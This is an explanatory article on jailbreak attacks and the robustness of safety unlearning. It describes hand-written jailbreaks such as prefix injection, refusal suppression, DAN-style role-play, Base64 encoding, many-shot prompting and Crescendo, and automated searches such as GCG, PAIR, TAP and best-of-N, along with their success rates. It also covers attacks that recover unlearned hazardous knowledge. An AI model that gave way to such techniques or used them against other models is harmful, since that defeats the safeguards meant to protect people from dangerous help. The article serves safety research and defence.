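# Jailbreak attacks on language models and the robustness of unlearning

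## What are jailbreaks and unlearning, and why compare them?

Developers train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one anyway. Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Researchers proposed it partly as a remedy for jailbreaks. But in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the knowledge that one leading unlearning method had supposedly deleted, and they adapted most of their attacks from known jailbreaks. That result is the main reason to study jailbreaks and the weaknesses of unlearning together.

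Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next token. Nearly all of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, including any hazardous material in the text. Łucki and colleagues point out that nobody can fully remove such material from a dataset that large. In safety training, which comes afterwards, people or other AI models compare candidate answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. When someone asks for help with a weapon, the preferred answer is a refusal to help. Safety training changes which answers the model gives but isn't designed to delete what it learned in pretraining.

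### Jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack using two prompts. The first, P, asks for a restricted behaviour, meaning something that safety training taught the model to avoid. A mild example from the paper asks what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. The attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic answer to P. In this setting, the attacker is an ordinary chat user who cannot see the model's weights, edit the developer's standing instructions or rewrite earlier messages.

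The attack fails if the model refuses P′ and succeeds if it gives an on-topic answer to P. A third label covers confused answers, such as a bath bomb recipe in reply to a question about bombs. Wei and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy, because they were studying refusal, but they noted anecdotally that jailbroken answers often looked accurate. They attributed the successes to two weaknesses of safety training: it competes with the model's other objectives, and it covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does.

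### Unlearning

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. European rules let people demand the deletion of their personal data, and a model trained on those data may still reproduce them after the company has wiped its databases. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the classical goal formally. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $F$ is the part of $D$ whose influence should disappear, and the retain set $R$ is everything else. An unlearning procedure takes a model trained on $D$ and returns a new model, $\Theta'$. The ideal for comparison is $\Theta_R$, a model trained from scratch on $R$ alone. Training involves chance, so the definition compares the distributions $\mathcal{L}$ of models that the two routes produce:

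$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau$$

Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical, and approximate if the distance between them stays within a chosen tolerance $\tau$. Retraining on $R$ would trivially meet the definition, but Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain in *Unlearning in LLMs* that this is far too expensive for models with billions of weights. Researchers therefore usually treat the retrained model as an ideal and don't build it.

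Safety researchers use "unlearning" more loosely. Nobody can list every document that taught a model about dangerous viruses, so they work with a sample. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used research papers as its forget set for biology and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. Its retain set, on which the model should work as before, was general text from Wikipedia. Yoon and colleagues object that this is no longer unlearning, because someone must make a policy decision about whether forgetting bomb-making includes forgetting ordinary chemistry, and because there is no retrained model to check the result against. They are right that the result isn't guaranteed to match a retrained model, since a model that fails questions about hazardous biology may still differ greatly from one that never read the papers. But the looser usage is common, and it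 is the relevant one for jailbreaks.

A model that refuses hazardous requests still has the hazardous knowledge, so one prompt that gets past the refusal can expose it. Li and colleagues argued that an unlearned model would be safer even after a successful jailbreak, because the knowledge would no longer be in the model. They also considered filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data, but noted that users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. A company that serves a model from its own computers could instead apply unlearning after any such fine-tuning and before the model answers anyone.

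Their first robustness test looked promising. An automated search for jailbreaks got an answer from the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, but got gibberish from the unlearned copy after 2,500 steps. The test used only two questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that even after perfect unlearning, a capable model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it kept. For example, a model that has unlearned a particular chemical synthesis may still know enough chemistry to work one out.

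### Removed or suppressed?

When an attack fails, unlearning may have removed the knowledge from the weights, or it may only have suppressed it, so that the knowledge is still there but does not come out under normal use. Testers cannot tell which from outputs alone. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists.

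*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal without needing a retrained model. For example, nobody could guess whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. It was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949, a model would have learned that date and then gone through the same unlearning. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between these two cases. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero: $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$. Suppression fails this test because the weights still contain the date, even if the model never states it.

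Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so researchers attack the model instead. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applies the simplest rule: if a model has truly unlearned something, no method should recover it. The rule is too strict if taken literally, since an attacker can always teach the model the material again. Łucki and colleagues avoid this problem by counting unlearning as a failure if an attack restores substantial accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data largely unrelated to the hazardous topic.

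Some unlearning methods aim to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by intention and place the widely used RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) among those meant to suppress. They also cite findings that methods meant to remove knowledge may also work by suppressing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes levels of unlearning that run from suppressed behaviour, through weakened knowledge, to true forgetting, and treats the last as an open challenge for large models.

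### What an attacker can have

How much suppression matters depends on the attacker's access. With the least access, which *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Some services also return output probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was. This grey-box access helps the attacker because the probabilities show whether a small change to the prompt brought the model closer to complying, even if it still refuses. Such access is becoming less common. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company's models return no such probabilities when they reason before answering, and users cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

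A fine-tuning service gives the attacker more control. The customer uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them, so the customer changes the weights without seeing them. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 10 examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 this way. OpenAI, however, closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

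Finally, an attacker may have the weights themselves, because the developer published them or someone leaked them. This is called white-box access, and it lets the attacker use the model without going through a company. Such access is no longer limited to weak models. According to *TamperBench* (2026), the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

Someone who runs the weights can also read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to answer. Unlike the weights, these change with each prompt. A model is a stack of layers, and for each token it carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, up through the stack. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The list can be treated as a point in a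 space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space have a recognisable role, such as pushing the model towards a refusal. An attacker who finds such a direction can remove it from the activations while the model runs.

A prompt attack changes only the text that goes into the model, while a tampering attack changes the model's weights or activations. The distinction depends on what the attacker changes, not on what the attacker can see. For example, someone making a prompt attack can use one model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would help most, then use the finished prompt against a different model through an ordinary chat window.

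Suppressing knowledge could therefore be enough for a model that users can reach only through a text interface, provided that no prompt undoes the suppression, but the knowledge must be removed from a model that anyone can download.

### Two yardsticks

Jailbreak researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a compliant answer. The judge of compliance may be a person, another language model or a simple program that looks for set phrases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that rates from different studies often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them, because the studies differ in their requests, judges and ways of counting. Counting alone can change the result. If a prompt works 5% of the time, an evaluator who tries it once per request will report about 5%,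 while one who makes 50 independent tries per request and counts any success will report about 92% for the same model.

Unlearning researchers more often use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues built to measure hazardous knowledge. In the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or a step towards it, so the team could publish the test without releasing the dangerous material itself. A high score alone does not make a model dangerous, because building a weapon also requires putting many facts together in the right order.

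Attack success rate measures a model's willingness to answer, while WMDP accuracy is meant to measure its knowledge. Wei and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful even if the model gives wrong instructions, which reveal nothing. A model may also refuse to answer a question while still assigning the highest probability to the correct option. WMDP evaluators therefore ignore what the model writes and take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability.

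That precaution does not fully work. Łucki and colleagues used a standard safety-training method to train one copy of a small model, Zephyr-7B, to refuse questions on the WMDP topics. Its biology accuracy dropped from 64.4% to 27.9%, slightly below the 29.9% of a copy unlearned with RMU. The knowledge was still largely there, because fine-tuning on five examples brought the score back to 57.3%. The score probably dropped because the training data paired each refusal with the correct option as the answer to avoid, which lowered the probability that the test measures. A low WMDP score can therefore result from suppressing knowledge rather than removing it, so the score after an attack is more informative than the score before it.

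A convenient way to express that second score is the gap recovered, the share of the lost accuracy that an attack restores:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy after attack} - \text{accuracy before attack}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy before attack}}$$

Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on WMDP from 65% to 30%, and an attack then raises it to 51%. The attack has recovered 21 of the 35 lost points, or 60% of the gap. The same formula works for a model whose accuracy fell because of safety training, so we can compare the two protections on one scale.

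The measure becomes less reliable when the original drop in accuracy is small. In the tests of Li and colleagues, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by about 36 points in biology but only 18 in cybersecurity, so a random change of three points would equal 8% of the gap in biology and 17% in cybersecurity. The measure also differs from the "recovery rate" of Deeb and Roger, who divide the attacked model's accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining. If the original model stayed at 65% in the example above, their recovery rate would be 78%, and an attack that achieved nothing would still score 46%.

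## How do hand-written jailbreak prompts get past refusal?

A hand-written jailbreak needs only ordinary language and a chat window. Wei and colleagues described two weaknesses in safety training. They said it conflicts with the model's other goals, which they called competing objectives, and covers less than pretraining does, which they called mismatched generalization. Researchers still use both categories. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a technical report on a language model, scores the model's safety against each category separately, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts known attacks by category.

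### Competing objectives

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree. Wei and colleagues argue that the potential for conflict is inherent in how developers train for safety, and they point to the training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In simplified form, training searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises

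$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ is high when people would prefer answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and for a harmful prompt the preferred answer is a refusal. The KL term measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of $\pi_0$, the model before this stage. The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text $z$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms. Only the reward $r$ favours refusing, so training has to balance safety against staying close to the original model and continuing text well. An attacker looks for prompts where the trained model puts those other two goals ahead of safety.

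In prefix injection, the simplest case, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking phrase that signals agreement. The model tends to comply because its training penalised refusing harmless instructions. It must then continue from that phrase, and in pretraining data a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the most likely continuation is an answer.

Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude, so they described their evidence as indirect. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested the tendency to continue text in six open-weight models by comparing complete harmful questions with versions that broke off mid-sentence. Every model gave harmful answers more often to the unfinished versions, and the models tended to refuse only after completing the sentence. In two small models, they also found neurons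 whose activity tracked the end of a sentence. Moderately amplifying these neurons made the models refuse sooner, which suggests that finishing the sentence had been delaying the refusal. However, two of the nine kinds of cue they used to leave a sentence open made the models safer than the complete question did, so the tendency to continue does not always override refusal.

Refusal suppression relies more on instruction-following. The attacker sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. Following them makes the tokens that normally start a refusal less likely, so the model is more likely to start answering, and once it has started it tends to continue. A milder version restricts vocabulary in a way that rules out the model's formal, professionally written refusals.

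In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker invents a character without restrictions and asks the model to speak as that character. The best-known example, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), gives dense instructions for playing the part and also asks the model to open its answers with the character's name, a form of prefix injection. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) proposes that a story changes the model's main task from being safe to telling the story well. In support, it reports that narrative prompts succeeded for all misinformation requests with GPT-4 and 33.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and attributes the gap to GPT-4's stronger creative training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

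Persuasion works on the same conflict by making a harmful request look legitimate, for example by presenting it as education. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes work in which researchers catalogued techniques that people use to persuade one another and rewrote harmful requests with each of them. They then trained a model on the results to rewrite new requests automatically.

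### Mismatched generalization

Peláez-González and colleagues note that developers produce much of their safety data by hand, so it cannot cover everything the model has learned to read. When a request falls outside that data, the model may understand it but not have learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a standard scheme for writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but safety training probably contains no harmful requests in that form. Simple ciphers, Morse code and deliberate misspellings exploit the same gap, as do milder disguises such as replacing a sensitive word with a synonym or splitting it into pieces.

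Rare languages are a less artificial case. A model may have seen enough of a rare language in pretraining to follow requests in it, even though its safety examples are mostly in other languages. Developers had reported that safety training carries over between languages, but Wei and colleagues saw the success of Base64 as a reason for caution about how far.

Some attacks in this group leave the request readable but make the task as a whole look unlike those on which the model learned to refuse. The attacker may ask for the answer in a rigid data format, place the request among many unrelated ones, or ask for text in the style of a particular website.

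All of these attacks work only on capable models. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read Base64, and 91% of its replies to the main Base64 attack were too confused to count as either refusals or answers. GPT-4 could read Base64, which made it vulnerable to the attack.

A model that only half understands an encoding may comply but give a useless answer. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) compared refusal rates with scores from StrongREJECT, a grading method that also considers whether a harmful answer is specific and convincing. The two measures agreed for most attacks, but for many that used ciphers and rare languages, the answers scored much lower than the refusal rates suggested. A low refusal rate under a cipher therefore overstates the present danger, though the paper warns that the threat may grow as models become more fluent in these encodings and languages.

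### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in early 2023. Their curated set of 32 requests combined all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 with 16 adapted from Anthropic's data on deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. These were hard targets, because developers had used such examples to guide safety training. A held-out set contained 317 requests that GPT-4 generated and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The team did not look at this set until it had finished collecting data, and it ran only the three best attacks on it, against GPT-4 and Claude. They labelled about 5,500 answers by hand.

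The table gives success rates on the curated set for the attacks that bear most directly on the theory.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and Base64 answer | 34% | 38% |
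| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 answer only | 6% | 3% |
| Popular role-play template | 75% | 0% |
| Six techniques combined | 94% | 81% |

The neutral greeting and the inverted style rules were controls that kept the shape of the prompt but removed the part that should matter if the theory is right. On GPT-4, replacing the agreeable prefix with a greeting cut successes from seven requests to two, close to the single success without any attack. Inverting the style rules cut successes from eight to none. The style result is fairly convincing, but a drop from seven to two out of 32 is weak evidence. The prefix comparison is uninformative for Claude, which refused every time under both versions.

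Encoding only the request or only the answer in Base64 rarely worked, while encoding both worked on about a third of requests. Wei and colleagues inferred that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model goes on to refuse. Prefix injection, their clearest case of competing objectives, exploits the same influence, so the Base64 attack may depend partly on it too, even though they present that attack as the clearest case of mismatched generalization.

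For all three models, at least one attack worked on every curated request. On the held-out set, at least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The paper's claim of success on over 96% of prompts is based on these results, so it applies to an attacker who can try several methods on each request. The best single attack worked on 93% of requests for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude.

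Claude resisted every role-play attack, apparently because it had learned to recognise the template rather than the harm. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless test request under the same templates. This defence did not work against other techniques, which together still got Claude to comply with every curated request.

### Long prompts and long conversations

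Wei and colleagues studied single prompts and left multi-turn attacks as an open question. Two later techniques rely on length instead of clever wording or disguise.

Many-shot prompting exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changes to its weights. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. Peláez-González and colleagues explain that longer context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) made room for many such examples, and that attackers can generate them with a model that has no safety training. They also cite an attack that used only a few examples and worked even when those examples were on a different topic from the final request. The examples therefore need not supply any of the missing information, because the model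 picks up the pattern of complying from them.

Peláez-González and colleagues classify many-shot prompting under competing objectives, which fits well because a long run of compliant answers makes another compliant answer the natural continuation, much as an agreeable prefix does. Mismatched generalization could also explain why the attack works, if safety training contained few prompts of that length and format. Deciding between the explanations would require an experiment that varies the two possible causes separately, for example by comparing long prompts of compliant examples with equally long prompts of unrelated text.

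Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation. The attacker opens with a harmless topic and moves towards the harmful one in small steps, often building on the model's last reply. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, cite a success rate above 70% for it. They explain that it is hard to detect because each message looks harmless by itself, so a safeguard that judges one message at a time finds nothing harmful.

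The two failure modes only partly explain Crescendo. Competing objectives explains why a model continues in the direction of its own earlier answers. Mismatched generalization would apply if safety training consisted mostly of openly harmful requests in short exchanges. But both start from a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly, and a Crescendo attacker may never make that request in a single message. The harm builds up across turns, and neither failure mode accounts for how a model should track it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put conversational attacks in a separate class in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*.

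### Does the theory predict, or only sort?

Wei and colleagues used the theory's two principles to build new attacks. On the curated requests, their best attack succeeded against GPT-4 94% of the time, compared with 75% for the best template from a popular jailbreak-sharing website, and the new attacks worked on requests the team had not seen. The theory also implies that training a model against one form of attack should leave it open to others, and Kim and colleagues found this in 2026. They trained a Llama model to refuse at once when a harmful sentence broke off in any of three ways. The model clearly improved on only one of the six ways left out of training, and it got worse on several.

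The theory is much weaker at predicting which attack will work on which model. The role-play template succeeded on 75% of curated requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. The competing-objectives explanation is consistent with both results because either objective can prevail, and nobody can measure the strength of each one beforehand. Kim and colleagues likewise explained only after the fact why two of their cues made models safer.

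Researchers also disagree about how to classify attacks. Wei and colleagues classify prefix injection as a case of competing objectives, but Peláez-González and colleagues classify a similar attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer directly, as mismatched generalization. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for cases where small changes to a prompt alter the model's behaviour, including the strings that automated searches find. They also add a "mixed" class for attacks that combine categories. The scheme is more complete with these additions, but it is less able to rule anything out.

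Shida and colleagues tested a compound attack on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The attack had three elements: a comparison of good and bad answers presented as teaching material, an expert persona, and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The comparison alone succeeded 14.3% of the time. Adding the persona raised this to 28.6%, adding the self-assessment instead raised it to 71.4%, and adding both also gave 71.4%. Shida and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to resist each element separately but not in combination, and counted this as support for mismatched generalization.

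The data don't fully support that reading. Shida and colleagues report results for only one of the three elements alone, so they don't establish that the model resisted the other two. They tested 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but every reported rate is a multiple of one seventh and matches the share of categories in which the attack succeeded. The evidence therefore looks more like seven outcomes per combination than 70. They also propose that extra tasks overload the model's safety reasoning, yet adding the persona to the strongest pair of elements made no difference. Competing objectives could explain the result equally well, since educational framing and expert roles both give the model more reason to help. Shida and colleagues give educational framing as an example of that failure mode.

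The two failure modes are best used to predict where weaknesses are likely. Attackers can use them to invent new prompts, and developers can see from them that fixing one technique will not fix the rest. However, they do not provide success rates, and many attacks fit both. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts to study how jailbreaks work and still described the underlying mechanisms as poorly understood.

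### The MLCommons taxonomy

A benchmark needs categories that different people will apply in the same way, and explanations of why a model failed are poorly suited to this. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, therefore classifies jailbreaks by what the attacker does to the prompt. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal et al., 2026) presented the scheme in February, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) adopted it unchanged in October.

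The taxonomy has four families, which divide into eight categories and seventeen specific mechanisms:

- Perturbation changes the wording or spelling of a request and keeps its meaning, for example through typos or paraphrase.
- Encoding abuse changes how the prompt represents the request, either with a code or by wrapping it in a structured format.
- Overt carriers use open persuasion or instruction, such as role-play or a direct command to ignore the rules.
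- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together, for example by placing harmless context before a harmful core.

MLCommons calls the scheme "mechanism-first", using "mechanism" to mean the visible manipulation of the prompt rather than the process inside the model. Each prompt must go into exactly one of the seventeen slots, according to its dominant technique. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it excludes prompts that mix techniques with none dominant, although Wei and colleagues found combinations to be the strongest attacks. The scheme also excludes multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), which compares classifications of prompt attacks, notes that the MLCommons categories are inconsistent, since some describe how an attacker searched for a prompt rather than how the prompt is built. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) instead uses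 seven families, including separate ones for persuasion and cognitive overload.

The October benchmark applied the taxonomy to eight open-weight models. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, and structured wrappers 32.8%. The rates for codes, direct commands to override the rules, and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%. The rate for codes may be low because some models could not read them, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, rather than because the models recognised the harm.

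These rates are rough. When the team checked its automated judge against human labels, the judge had marked 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. At that error rate, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still be rated unsafe 37.9% of the time, a higher rate than for any category in the benchmark. The judge must therefore have made this error less often on the benchmark, but the results do not show how much less often.

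If the ranking holds, success rates vary widely within each of the two failure modes. Role-play and direct commands both exploit competing objectives, yet one succeeded more than twice as often as the other. Wei and colleagues classify both structured formats and codes as examples of mismatched generalization, and the gap between those two was about as large.

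## How are jailbreaks found by automated search?

Writing jailbreaks by hand takes time and ingenuity. An attacker can automate the work with a program that proposes a prompt, tests it on a model, scores the result and uses the score to decide what to try next. The proposals can come from calculations using a model's weights, from another language model, or from random changes to the request.

### Gradient search

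The best-known gradient method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attacker appends a string of about 20 tokens to the harmful request. GCG searches for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request. Prefix injection relies on the same kind of opening, but the attacker asks for it in words instead of calculating which tokens make it likely. The tokens GCG finds may mean nothing to a reader.

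Let $x$ be the request, $s$ the added string and $y^*$ the agreeable opening, which is $H$ tokens long. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_i \mid x, s, y^*_{1:i-1})$$

The loss is about 6.9 if the model gives the opening a probability of one in a thousand, and about 0.7 if the probability is one in two. Zou and colleagues optimized the string to produce the opening rather than a full answer because a request has many possible answers, and targeting a full answer would make the string specific to one request. They included the restatement because a string optimized only to produce a word of agreement might work by making the model ignore the request and do something harmless.

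The search has to swap whole tokens because they come from a fixed vocabulary and can't be adjusted by small amounts. With 20 positions and tens of thousands of tokens, there are hundreds of thousands of possible single swaps, too many to test at every step. The gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once by measuring how the loss would change if the input could shift slightly from the current token towards each alternative. This estimate is rough because a real swap replaces the whole token. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist, keeps the swap with the lowest loss and repeats.

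An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way, but at each step it chose in advance which position in the string to change, while GCG considers changes at every position. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the same number of model runs per step, a single GCG string worked on 84% of requests that the search had not used, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt.

To get one string that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests, bringing in each new request only once the string worked on the earlier ones. They also added up losses across several models. The resulting strings worked on models not used in the search. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of plain requests, but 34.3% when the team added the best string found on Vicuna, a family of open models. Trying several strings on each request and counting any success raised the rate to 86.6%. The corresponding figures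 for GPT-4 were 8.0%, 34.5% and 46.9%. Claude 2's rate never exceeded 2.1%.

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which Zou and colleagues suspected helped the strings transfer to OpenAI's models. They also found that a long search could overfit the strings to the source models, so that success on other models began to fall while the loss on the source models was still improving slightly. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), transfer varied by attack, and newer models did not consistently resist it. A newer gradient method called DSN succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-3.5, 13% with GPT-4o and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4, while another optimised attack succeeded on 9% with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.

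Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied why some strings transfer. They generated 100 GCG strings for each of 100 harmful questions on each of four open models. For each model they also computed a refusal direction $v$, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. They then measured how far a string pushed the model's activation $a$ away from that direction:

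$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + string}}, v \rangle$$

Strings that pushed the model's activations further from the refusal direction worked on more requests, and requests that activated this direction only weakly without a string were easier to break. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in how well strings transferred between them. A string that works broadly therefore seems to weaken refusal regardless of topic. Ball and colleagues also raised success rates by building these findings into the search, which suggests that these relationships are more than correlations.

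Attacks may also transfer between models because models trained on similar data learn the same useful but fragile patterns, an idea Zou and colleagues cite from image recognition. An input that exploits those patterns in one model can then work on another. The transfer isn't symmetrical. Ball and colleagues found that strings from Llama 3.2, the harder model to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama 3.2.

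Researchers have also adapted GCG to attack unlearned models. A separate concern with these attacks is that such an extensive search could put part of the answer into the adversarial string itself.

### Search by another model

An attacker can use a language model to rewrite jailbreak prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), by Chao, Robey and colleagues, presents a method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). An attacker model receives the harmful goal and a suggested tactic, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, and writes a prompt. The target model answers without seeing any earlier attempts, and a judge scores the answer to decide whether it counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, assesses the attempt and writes a new prompt.

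Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each request, with at most three rounds in each, so an attack used no more than 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 queries on average.

The search's results depend on how accurate its judge is. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels on 100 examples and chose the one with the fewest false alarms that still agreed reasonably well with people. It wrongly flagged 7% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 47% of those that were. Missed jailbreaks make the attack look weaker than it is. False alarms matter more in a search than in a single test because the search stops at the first answer the judge accepts, and each extra try gives the judge another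 chance to accept an answer that isn't a jailbreak.

PAIR can waste queries on poor prompts or get stuck on an unpromising idea. *Tree of Attacks* (2023), by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, addresses both problems with a method called TAP. At each round, the attacker model writes several variations instead of one. An evaluator model discards those that look unlikely to work, and the rest go to the target. After the target responds, the search keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method.

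Mehrotra and colleagues then removed each addition in turn. With only one variation per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, so branching accounts for most of the extra success. Without early discarding, success stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Discarding therefore accounts for most of the reduction in queries.

PAIR and TAP do not change the attacker model's weights. Newer methods train the attacker model by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce high-scoring prompts. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi et al., 2026) explains that this training is difficult when the target refuses almost everything, because the attacker model cannot learn from attempts that all score zero.

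### Repeated sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request and sends it to the model, repeating this until an answer is harmful or the budget runs out. The attack needs neither gradients nor a clever attacker model. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of requests when each was sent once unaltered, 41% within 100 altered tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 50% within 100 tries, which cost $9.

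Even successful altered prompts do not work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent one again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. On GPT-4o, 500 altered tries still succeeded on 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the plain wording. The attack seems to work by making the model's behaviour more variable and giving the attacker many attempts.

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

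$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each try succeeds with probability $p = 0.5\%$ and the attacker makes $N = 100$ tries, all of them fail with probability $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$, so the attacker succeeds about 39% of the time. With 1,000 tries, the attacker succeeds over 99% of the time.

Real curves rise more slowly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack works on 5% of tries for one request in ten and never works for the other nine. The average is still 0.5% per try, but 100 tries would break only about 10% of the requests, and more tries would hardly help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, measured such a gap on Gemma-2-9B. Individual tries succeeded 4.3% of the time, which would break about 99% of requests after 100 tries if all were equally hard, but the attack broke 62%.

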